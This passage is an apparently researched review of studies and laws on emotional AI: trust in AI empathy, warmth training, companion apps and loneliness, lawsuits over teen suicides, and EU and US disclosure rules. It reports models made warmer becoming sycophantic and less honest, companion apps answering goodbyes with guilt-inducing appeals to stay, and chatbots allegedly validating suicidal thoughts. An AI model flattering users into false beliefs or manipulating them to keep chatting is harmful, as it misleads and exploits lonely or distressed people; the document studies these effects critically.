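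Distrust of an AI headline isn't necessarily prejudice. Altay and Gilardi attribute it to people's assumption that AI did the whole job, and readers have some reason to worry about news that no journalist has checked. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the stated reason for using AI was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money. This suggests that people weren't simply reacting out of a blanket dislike of machines.

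The penalty can also apply to people who use AI. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not the disclosure was voluntary. Both explanations could apply here, since people may dislike the tool or conclude that its user made less effort.

The evidence on effort complicates Perry's argument. Wenger and colleagues asked participants to rate how much effort had gone into each reply, and participants rated the AI replies higher than the human ones. They may have been judging how much work a person would have needed to write the same reply. In two of the studies, though, perceived effort raised empathy ratings more for human replies than for AI ones, which fits the idea that effort means more when it comes from a person.

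Cameron says frequent AI users were no more likely to choose AI empathy, so unfamiliarity with AI does not seem to explain the preference for humans. Festor and colleagues found that people with a favourable attitude to AI rated the advice higher, whatever its source. They did not report whether the label penalty was smaller among those people, which would be a more direct test of prejudice.

The existing results suggest that when people seek comfort, they care whether anyone is behind the words, and that they also have some general distrust of AI. An experiment could separate the two by sending every participant an AI-written reply, labelled as such. Researchers would tell half the participants that a person had read their story and chosen the reply for them, and the other half that nobody had read it. The first group should feel considerably more comforted than the second if people mainly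 want someone to care, but only slightly more, if at all, if they mainly dislike machine-written text.

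## Does convincing emotion lead people to trust a system too much?

Some experiments suggest that convincing emotion makes people rely on AI systems too much, but the results conflict. There is better evidence that training a model to sound warm can make it wrong more often, which harms its users even if they trust it no more than before.

### How much trust is too much?

People trust a system appropriately when they rely on it about as much as its reliability and conduct warrant. They overtrust it when they rely on it more than that, for example by accepting its wrong answers or by confiding a secret to a product whose owner will use the secret for advertising. They can also trust it too little. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) call accepting incorrect AI answers "overreliance" and rejecting correct ones "underreliance".

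Suppose, with invented figures, that a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its user accepts 95% of its answers, whether right or wrong. The user accepts 19 of the 20 errors and rejects four correct answers. If the developer makes the system warmer and it then gets only 70 answers right, a user who still accepts 95% of answers will accept 28 or 29 errors. The user trusts the system no more than before, but that trust is less justified because the system is less accurate.

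A high acceptance rate can be reasonable. If this user would get only 60 questions right alone and has no way to check the answers, accepting all of them is the best policy. It becomes overtrust when the user could have checked, or when an error would do so much harm that it would be better not to act on the answer. To demonstrate overtrust, an experiment therefore has to show that people follow a warm system when they shouldn't, not only that they find it persuasive.

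Simulated emotion could lead people to trust an AI too much in two ways. They may mistake it for a human and assume that it will keep a confidence or feel bad about misleading them. Or they may know that it is an AI but take its warmth as a sign that it is competent or has their interests at heart. Telling people that they are talking to an AI should correct the first mistake, but it may do little about the second.

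### Trusting a supposed human

People may reveal more to a chatbot when they are told it is a person. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025), 22 adults talked with two chatbots that followed the same script, with questions about health, work, social life and personal goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam.

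Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that participants wrote longer answers to Sam, the chatbot introduced as human, and found that conversation more comforting. But their answers to the other chatbot, D12, expressed stronger emotions, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier. So whether they "disclosed more" to Sam depends on whether disclosure is measured by the length of the answers or the strength of the emotions in them. They did not rate either chatbot as significantly more trustworthy than the other.

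Most participants also suspected that both partners were chatbots, so the experiment can't show what people reveal when they are fooled. Laban takes this to mean that a human name and introduction are enough to make people more open, but participants may instead have guessed what the researchers expected. Students in the much larger closeness experiment also wrote slightly more to partners they thought were human, so the effect on length is probably real but small. Neither experiment shows overtrust, because longer answers are not necessarily more private and nobody misused what participants wrote.

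Persuasion is a stricter test, because researchers can measure whether people change their minds. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported claim they believed. GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds of chat. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

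Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other claims by about five. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people, regardless of who seemed to be presenting them.

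A later experiment with a similar design reached a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and had them debate a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Some believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points, compared with seven for people who knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people might feel less judged by a machine, but participants considered the supposed human more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide.

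Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people in the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left the more trusting participants among the roughly 180 who remained. If the 87 had changed their minds only as much as the AI-label group did, including them would have reduced the human label's lead from about six points to four. If they had not changed their minds at all, the lead would have been under two points. The exclusions could therefore explain much of the lead, although the researchers found no difference in age, education or initial belief between the people they excluded and those they kept.

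The subject may also matter, because people are warier of AI in medicine than in many other fields. They may also have become warier of AI in general between the two experiments. Both projects used AI to correct false beliefs, so any extra trust participants placed in a supposed human probably benefited them. The same trust would help someone who used a chatbot to spread false claims, and Ballot and colleagues warn that their result gives such people a reason to hide that they are using AI.

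These dialogues relied on argument rather than emotion. Fan and Liu's study of emotional voices is more relevant. Listeners said they were more willing to follow advice from a speaker they believed was human, but the study did not measure whether they followed it. In the group chats with hidden AI teammates, trust ratings depended heavily on whether the AI was supportive or contrary, so passing for human did not guarantee trust.

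### What warmth training does to a model's answers

When people know they are dealing with an AI, the question is whether its warmth indicates how reliable it is. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that warmer models were less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations with people, instructing it to make the replies warmer but keep their meaning and facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama, on the rewritten conversations.

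The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the largest increase was 8.6 points, in medicine.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as the user saying they felt sad, or had the user suggest a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case.

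| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. Researchers call this tendency to endorse a user's views sycophancy. Sycophancy is especially troubling in a product meant to comfort people, because users are likely to be sad when they use it. In the invented example above, an increase of 11.9 points would bring the total to about 32 errors in 100 answers, and the user would accept 30 of them.

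Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the increase only from 7.4 points to 7.0. All but the smallest model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The researchers also trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points below to three points above those of the originals, so training on these conversations did not by itself cause the increase.

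Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth made the models less reliable. They rebuilt the training data as a larger set of 15,870 conversations. They also trained models on ChatGPT's original replies, with no change of tone, a comparison the earlier study lacked. These models often became less reliable too. Llama's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% whether it learned from the original replies or the warm ones. On school mathematics, its accuracy fell from 39% to 25% with the original replies but rose to 41% with the warm ones.

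Shi and colleagues argue that models lose accuracy when they are trained on casual conversations and then tested on a different kind of task. This could fit the results for the cold models, because training on these conversations may reduce accuracy in a way that a direct, concise style makes up for and a warm style does not. The two projects used different models and amounts of data, so neither shows how much of the original decline came from warmth.

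Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments suggests that warmth itself can make a model less honest. They trained models on a smaller set of examples that resembled the test questions, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to the subject. With the warm tone, Llama's accuracy on general knowledge and common misconceptions hardly changed. But its score on a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure fell from 50% to 27% with the warm tone, and to 42% with the varied tone. The other two models also scored lower for honesty with constant warmth than with a varied tone. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but evidently a model can keep its knowledge and still become less willing to contradict someone.

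A developer may be able to avoid some of this drawback by training a model to comfort people when they are upset and to be direct about facts. But training Llama to vary its tone in this way did not solve the problem of flattery. The model resisted the user's opinion in only 3.7% of cases before the training and 9.6% afterwards.

### Do people follow a warm chatbot's mistakes?

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' answers, but not whether anyone believed them. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 199 people, who answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant diversity. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each, and three of its suggestions were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot or look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

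About half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one that gave the same suggestions but added emojis and friendly language. The warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and ended by offering to explore the topic together, so it was somewhat flattering as well as warm.

Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one, so a person who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's errors would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's. The estimate is imprecise, and the true odds could be anywhere from 8% higher to almost four times as high.

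Agreement with correct answers rose by nearly as much, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, rather than worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This resembles the difference between bias and sensitivity in source detection. Whether this does harm depends on how reliable the system is. If a chatbot is usually right, accepting more of its answers could even improve a person's own.

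In this experiment, warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily pick another wrong one. Warmth also didn't significantly change how often people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking was mostly habitual, since 82 participants visited other websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who already trusted chatbots checked less.

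The two chatbots also differed only modestly in warmth. Participants rated even the neutral one 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one. Comparing the warm chatbot with a colder one might have shown a larger effect, but most people now use chatbots that are friendly by default, so the neutral version was a realistic alternative.

Earlier studies of warmth had mixed results. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and others in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was objectively worse. They also cite work by Xiao and others in which a warm style made using chatbots seem less risky but did not make people more accepting of them.

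A chatbot can influence people without expressing emotion. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a 2024 experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter in which people estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one, and less weight when the explanation suggested that the advice was poor. People can adjust their reliance when they see a reason to, so a warm but wrong answer is most dangerous when nothing else in it looks suspicious.

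### Apparent feelings and apparent intelligence

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) found that, among 410 American adults, those who attributed more feeling to ChatGPT followed its advice less. Participants rated how capable they thought ChatGPT was of ten states related to feeling, such as happiness and guilt, and ten related to intelligence, such as planning and memory. They also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. The result is the opposite of what we would expect if warmth works by making a system seem to have feelings.

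People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice much more often, while those who credited it with more feeling took its advice slightly less often. The researchers suggest that an emotional AI may seem volatile or biased, and so less suited to questions of fact.

People who considered ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general, but they were, if anything, slightly less likely to follow it. Measuring only stated trust would have suggested that believing an AI is conscious makes people rely on it. This is a reason to be cautious about the many studies that measure trust with a rating scale, including those of voices and group chats.

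The experiment did not test whether participants relied on ChatGPT too much. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as people's own first answers, so switching did not change average accuracy, which stayed at about 63%. The researchers also did not vary how emotional ChatGPT seemed. People who believe that an AI has feelings may differ from others in many ways, so we can't conclude from the results that an emotional style would make anyone take less advice.

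They also concern population figures, for which feelings are irrelevant. Colombatto and colleagues note that a capacity for emotion may matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health. Overtrust in such advice is harder to measure, because researchers usually can't say which answer was wrong. Yet people do ask AI for it, and *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users of companion chatbots who relied on them to interpret other people's behaviour.

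Regular users of social AI, such as the companion app Replika, considered ChatGPT more conscious than other participants did, but took its advice less often in the population task. They may have learned from experience that a chatbot can be good company and still get facts wrong, or been more sceptical of factual advice to begin with.

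## Does knowing it is an AI protect users of companion apps?

People can become attached to a companion they know is software, and can stay longer when the app sends messages pleading with them not to go. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, and the students in the closeness experiment warmed to partners labelled as AI. Users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI chose an AI on purpose, so mistaking it for a person can't be the main cause of any harm. Harm is more likely to come from replies that feel caring, constant availability, memory of past conversations, or designs that reward staying.

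### Do companions relieve loneliness?

Users of companion apps commonly report less loneliness and greater well-being, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which also cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Users are the best judges of whether a conversation comforted them, but they can't know how they would have felt without the app. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its study of companion users from Reddit, who were already invested in these systems. People who gave up on their companions are probably less likely to join such forums.

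Experiments also show short-term relief from loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that talking to an AI companion helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant. It also found relief in a week-long study, and feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

A two-week trial was less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. The comparison somewhat favoured the human partners because, according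 to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the students had briefly met them in person.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy when talking to a person. The lead researcher, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people feel less lonely when they can also care for someone else. If so, knowing that the companion is an AI may limit its benefit, because users have less reason to think it needs anything from them.

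Other trials had different results, partly because they used different comparisons. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) compared university students assigned Flourish, a wellness app, to a control group. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among students assigned the app. The control group didn't get the app, so some of the benefit could have come from having a new routine or expecting the app to help.

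### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

The best-known trial of longer use tested ChatGPT rather than a companion app. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

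On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used the chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These differences were only a few hundredths of a point on four- and five-point scales.

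The more worrying result is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and showed more dependence and compulsive use. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes but ranged from one minute to almost 28. Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use at random, so heavier users may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the chatbot.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 participants go through a breakup during the month. They chat for 15 minutes a day and finish with a loneliness score of 3. The other 80 chat for five minutes a day and finish with a score of 2. Heavy users are then one point lonelier even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as the researchers did, wouldn't remove this gap, because the breakups happened later. Loneliness may also lead to heavy use, which may then deepen loneliness.

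The trial also can't show what happens to devoted users of companion apps. About 72% of its participants had never used a companion chatbot, and average emotional dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Which comes first?

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether chatbot use rises before or after loneliness does. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. They surveyed participants four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

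Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. Increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The results suggest that chatbot use and loneliness could each increase the other, but they don't establish either effect, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

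In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use the companion app Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The researchers suggest that companions displace human contact. But they measured all three in the same survey, so some users may have lost touch with friends before turning to the app. More than 60% of the original participants did not take the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

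Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), on earlier work from the same laboratory, reports lower well-being among users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. These users may have had low well-being before they started using the app.

A randomized experiment gives clearer evidence about cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect equivalent to the average person in that group being less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. The effect was still present two weeks later. Participants also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked family or colleagues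 for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

Participants knew which group they were in, though, and those who abstained for two weeks could earn $80 for it, compared with $5.71 for the others. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group had dropped out. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result may not apply to companion apps.

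The study also found that how much people used AI each day made no measurable difference to how much they benefited from stopping. This complicates the case against heavy use, because if time with AI caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained the most. People who had held an account for longer did gain more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI had become a more established part of their routines.

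### Attachment to something known to be software

People can become more attached to an AI while enjoying it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a version of Meta's Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to its internal activity. Depending on the pattern's strength, the model ranged from cold and formal to joking, expressing emotion and claiming to have lived experiences.

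In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to four points. Yet over the month, participants with the relationship-seeking versions reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended, and more interest in future AI companionship. They felt better immediately after talking to these versions, but a month of such conversations did not improve their emotional or social health compared with the cold versions.

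Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their ratings showed that they liked the AI less over time but felt sadder to leave it. This pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction. The percentage is also not alarming by itself, since about 25% of people would fit the description if both ratings went up or down at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. The researchers estimate that one additional person would show the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. For warm versions combined with emotional topics, the estimate was one for every 11.

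Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5, halfway between the unaltered model and the warmest version, which put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to a setting of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to that peak.

Half of the experimental conditions gave the model access to a participant's previous chats. Participants clearly noticed, but this access had little effect on most measures of attachment and none on health. Warm models seemed more personalised even without access to earlier chats. However, a month of short conversations can't show how a model that remembered years of personal conversations would affect users.

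A companion that always takes the user's side may also make human company seem less satisfying. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,364 people who either discussed personal matters with one of three AI systems for three weeks or used none. People with a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with a neutral one. The sycophantic AI's users did not spend less time with others, and they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

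Talking to an AI about personal matters also makes people more willing to do it again. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports further results from the MIT and OpenAI trial. Over the four weeks, the share of participants who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, but it barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

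The researchers assigned topics at random, so this is better evidence of cause than the link between heavy use and loneliness. But it covers only what people said they would choose, not whom they later turned to. A growing preference for AI also isn't necessarily harmful if a person has nobody suitable to talk to or needs help at three in the morning. None of these trials varied constant availability on its own, so how much it contributes to attachment is still unknown.

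### Appeals to stay

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye with an emotional appeal. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by having GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then send a prepared farewell. They collected 200 replies from each app and checked each reply for attempts to keep the user there, such as inducing guilt or ignoring the goodbye.

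They found such tactics in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, the wellness app, produced none, and including it lowers the average to about 31%. The farewells were scripted, although the paper's summary calls them "real", so the percentages measure how the apps respond to a short test conversation, not how often users encounter these tactics. Only 12% and 23% of actual conversations recorded on two platforms contained a farewell, although farewells were more common in long conversations.

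The audit also doesn't show that the companies planned these replies. Several of the apps host characters that users created, and a model playing a jealous lover may produce a jealous goodbye even if no one designed it to retain customers. But the companies profit from longer use through advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they have little reason to remove replies that keep users chatting.

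These replies do keep people talking. In a separate experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The table shows what they did on average.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
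| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, but from a very low baseline. Even the most effective reply kept people only about 80 seconds longer than a polite goodbye. The experiment involved a single conversation, so it can't show whether repeated appeals lead to hours of unwanted use.

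Participants knew that Jessie was an AI, but in a sample of those who answered a manipulative reply, about 43% did so politely, and some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promised extra remark, while anger led some people to send more messages in protest. Enjoyment did not explain the increase. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app, so a company that uses them to prolong chats may lose customers.

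### Children and people in crisis

Telling users of a companion app "this is an AI" contradicts only the belief some may have that a human is typing the replies. Others accept that the companion is software but believe it is conscious and loves them. Some believe neither but find it hard to stop using the app.

Young children may not have a stable idea of what a chatbot is. In *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, Kitson (2026) reports on interviews with parents whose children were convinced a person was inside the computer or phone. Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, says that AI is disrupting the way children learn to tell people from objects. The interviews suggest that some children misunderstand what a chatbot is even when their parents know. But the interviews relied on parents' accounts and didn't test the children, and they can't show how common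 the belief is or whether it lasts.

Teenagers are a different case, since most can understand that a companion is software. Zhang and colleagues cite an American survey in which about three-quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion. The more important question for teenagers may be whether they can resist a companion that is always available and seldom disagrees.

Turkle also says that adults who form a connection with a machine start to think it is alive and loves them. The British trial offers some support for a milder version of this claim. After a month, people who had used relationship-seeking models scored 11 points higher on a 100-point scale for whether AI seems conscious, and about five points higher for whether it really is conscious and has feelings. Most participants still believed that AI isn't conscious. A single conversation had no such effect on whether people thought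 AI really is conscious, so people's beliefs about a companion can change with use, even if they know at the outset that it is software.

The danger may be greater for people who are losing touch with reality. Kitson mentions a warning from researchers at Oxford and University College London about a "feedback loop" in which chatbots reinforce a form of psychosis. A person could know that the chatbot is an AI and still take its agreement as proof that neighbours are spying on them. The delusion could also be about the AI itself. Someone who believes it is a trapped, conscious being, for example, may take a reminder that it is software as confirmation.

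For people in crisis, getting a suitable response matters more than knowing it came from an AI. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which a small percentage of companion users disclosed mental health crises and often received inadequate or potentially harmful replies. But Kirk and colleagues cite reports that companions have helped some users with suicidal thoughts. Because these outcomes are rare, trials of the general population can't show whether the harms outweigh the benefits. If one user in 1,000 came to serious harm, a trial of 2,000 people would include only about two such cases.

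### What the lawsuits allege

In the best-known case against Character.AI, Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The complaint alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and was too young to understand that it wasn't real. The New York Times reported that he did know it wasn't a person, and that a message above the chat reminded users that the characters' words were made up. If the report was right, neither his knowledge nor the reminder prevented a strong attachment, although that doesn't establish what caused his death.

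Character.AI offered condolences, announced new safety measures and contested the claims in court. In January 2026, court filings showed that the company and Google, a co-defendant, had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

The claims against OpenAI concern ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion app. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies causing his death. It argues that he misused ChatGPT and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It has since introduced parental controls. Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025. Four concern people who died by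 suicide, and in the other three, users allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or caused other psychological harm. OpenAI said that it was reviewing those suits and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

None of these allegations requires a user to have mistaken ChatGPT for a person. Someone can confide in ChatGPT while knowing it is software, and a chatbot can encourage a delusion unrelated to what the chatbot is.

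## What do disclosure rules require, and can they work?

Disclosure rules can correct a user's false belief that a chatbot is a person. They are much less likely to stop people from trusting a warm chatbot too much or growing dependent on it, because most of those users already know it isn't a person. As of December 2026, such rules are in force in the EU, California and New York, and other US states have passed laws that take effect in 2027.

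### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the Act's term for developers, to design chatbots, voice assistants and AI companions so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. The rule does not apply where this is already obvious, or to systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime.

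In guidelines for national authorities, the European Commission (2026) says one prominent notice is usually enough. It expects periodic reminders where users may be children, in distress or likely to become attached, and gives AI companions as an example. A provider can't satisfy the rule with a line in its terms and conditions or by calling the system an "assistant". The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

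Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *You Talkin' to Me*, a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives 2 February 2027 as the deadline for making watermark detection work across systems. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes and some published texts. The maximum fine for breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

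Much AI-written sympathy falls outside the notice rule. Someone who has ChatGPT write a condolence message to a friend doesn't have to disclose it, because the use is purely personal. The rule also doesn't apply when a professional properly reviews an AI's reply before sending it, because the recipient is dealing with a person.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers only companion chatbots. It requires operators to give notice that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. The rules are stricter for users the operator knows are minors. Operators must always tell these users that they are talking to an AI and, during a continuing conversation, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators also need a procedure for responding to any user who expresses suicidal thoughts.

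New York requires reminders every three hours for adults too. Higley (2026) reports in *Ask the expert* that these must include the statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". California's wording is safer because it concerns only the source. No detection test could confirm New York's statement, even if most people would accept it.

| Rule | In force since | Who must disclose | When | Reminders | Consequences of a breach |
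|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Provider of the AI system | By the first interaction, unless obvious | Expected in riskier settings, such as companion apps | Fines |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operator of the companion chatbot | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | Every three hours for known minors | People harmed can sue for damages |
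| New York, companion law | November 2025 | Operator of the companion | At the start | Every three hours for everyone | As enacted, penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026), but several are not yet in force. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and a table by WashU Law lists 1 July 2027 for Idaho and Nebraska. Washington will require reminders every three hours, and some states have chosen hourly reminders for minors, as a map in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows. Oregon will let individuals sue for statutory damages, a sum fixed by law, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

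### When is it obvious that a chatbot is an AI?

The EU and California have opposite defaults. An EU provider must tell people they are dealing with an AI unless it can show that this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". A Californian operator has to tell adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway.

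The Commission wants to limit the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. Suppose this means that 95% of people recognise the AI and 5% mistake a human for one. To do this from the messages alone, they would need a d′ of about 3.3. Participants in the group chats with hidden AI teammates had a d′ of 0.12, and even the readers who easily spotted chatbots' answers about eye disease reached only 2.3.

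If judges perform near chance, nothing in the conversation can make the AI obvious, so the setting has to. Someone who installs an app that advertises AI characters knows what they are before the first message, but a customer writing to a helpdesk may not know that an AI is replying. The Commission's examples mostly fit this reasoning. It exempts coding assistants available only to professional developers and characters in some single-player games, but not helpdesk chatbots or lifelike robotic pets. It also warns that people who know chatbots exist don't necessarily recognise one.

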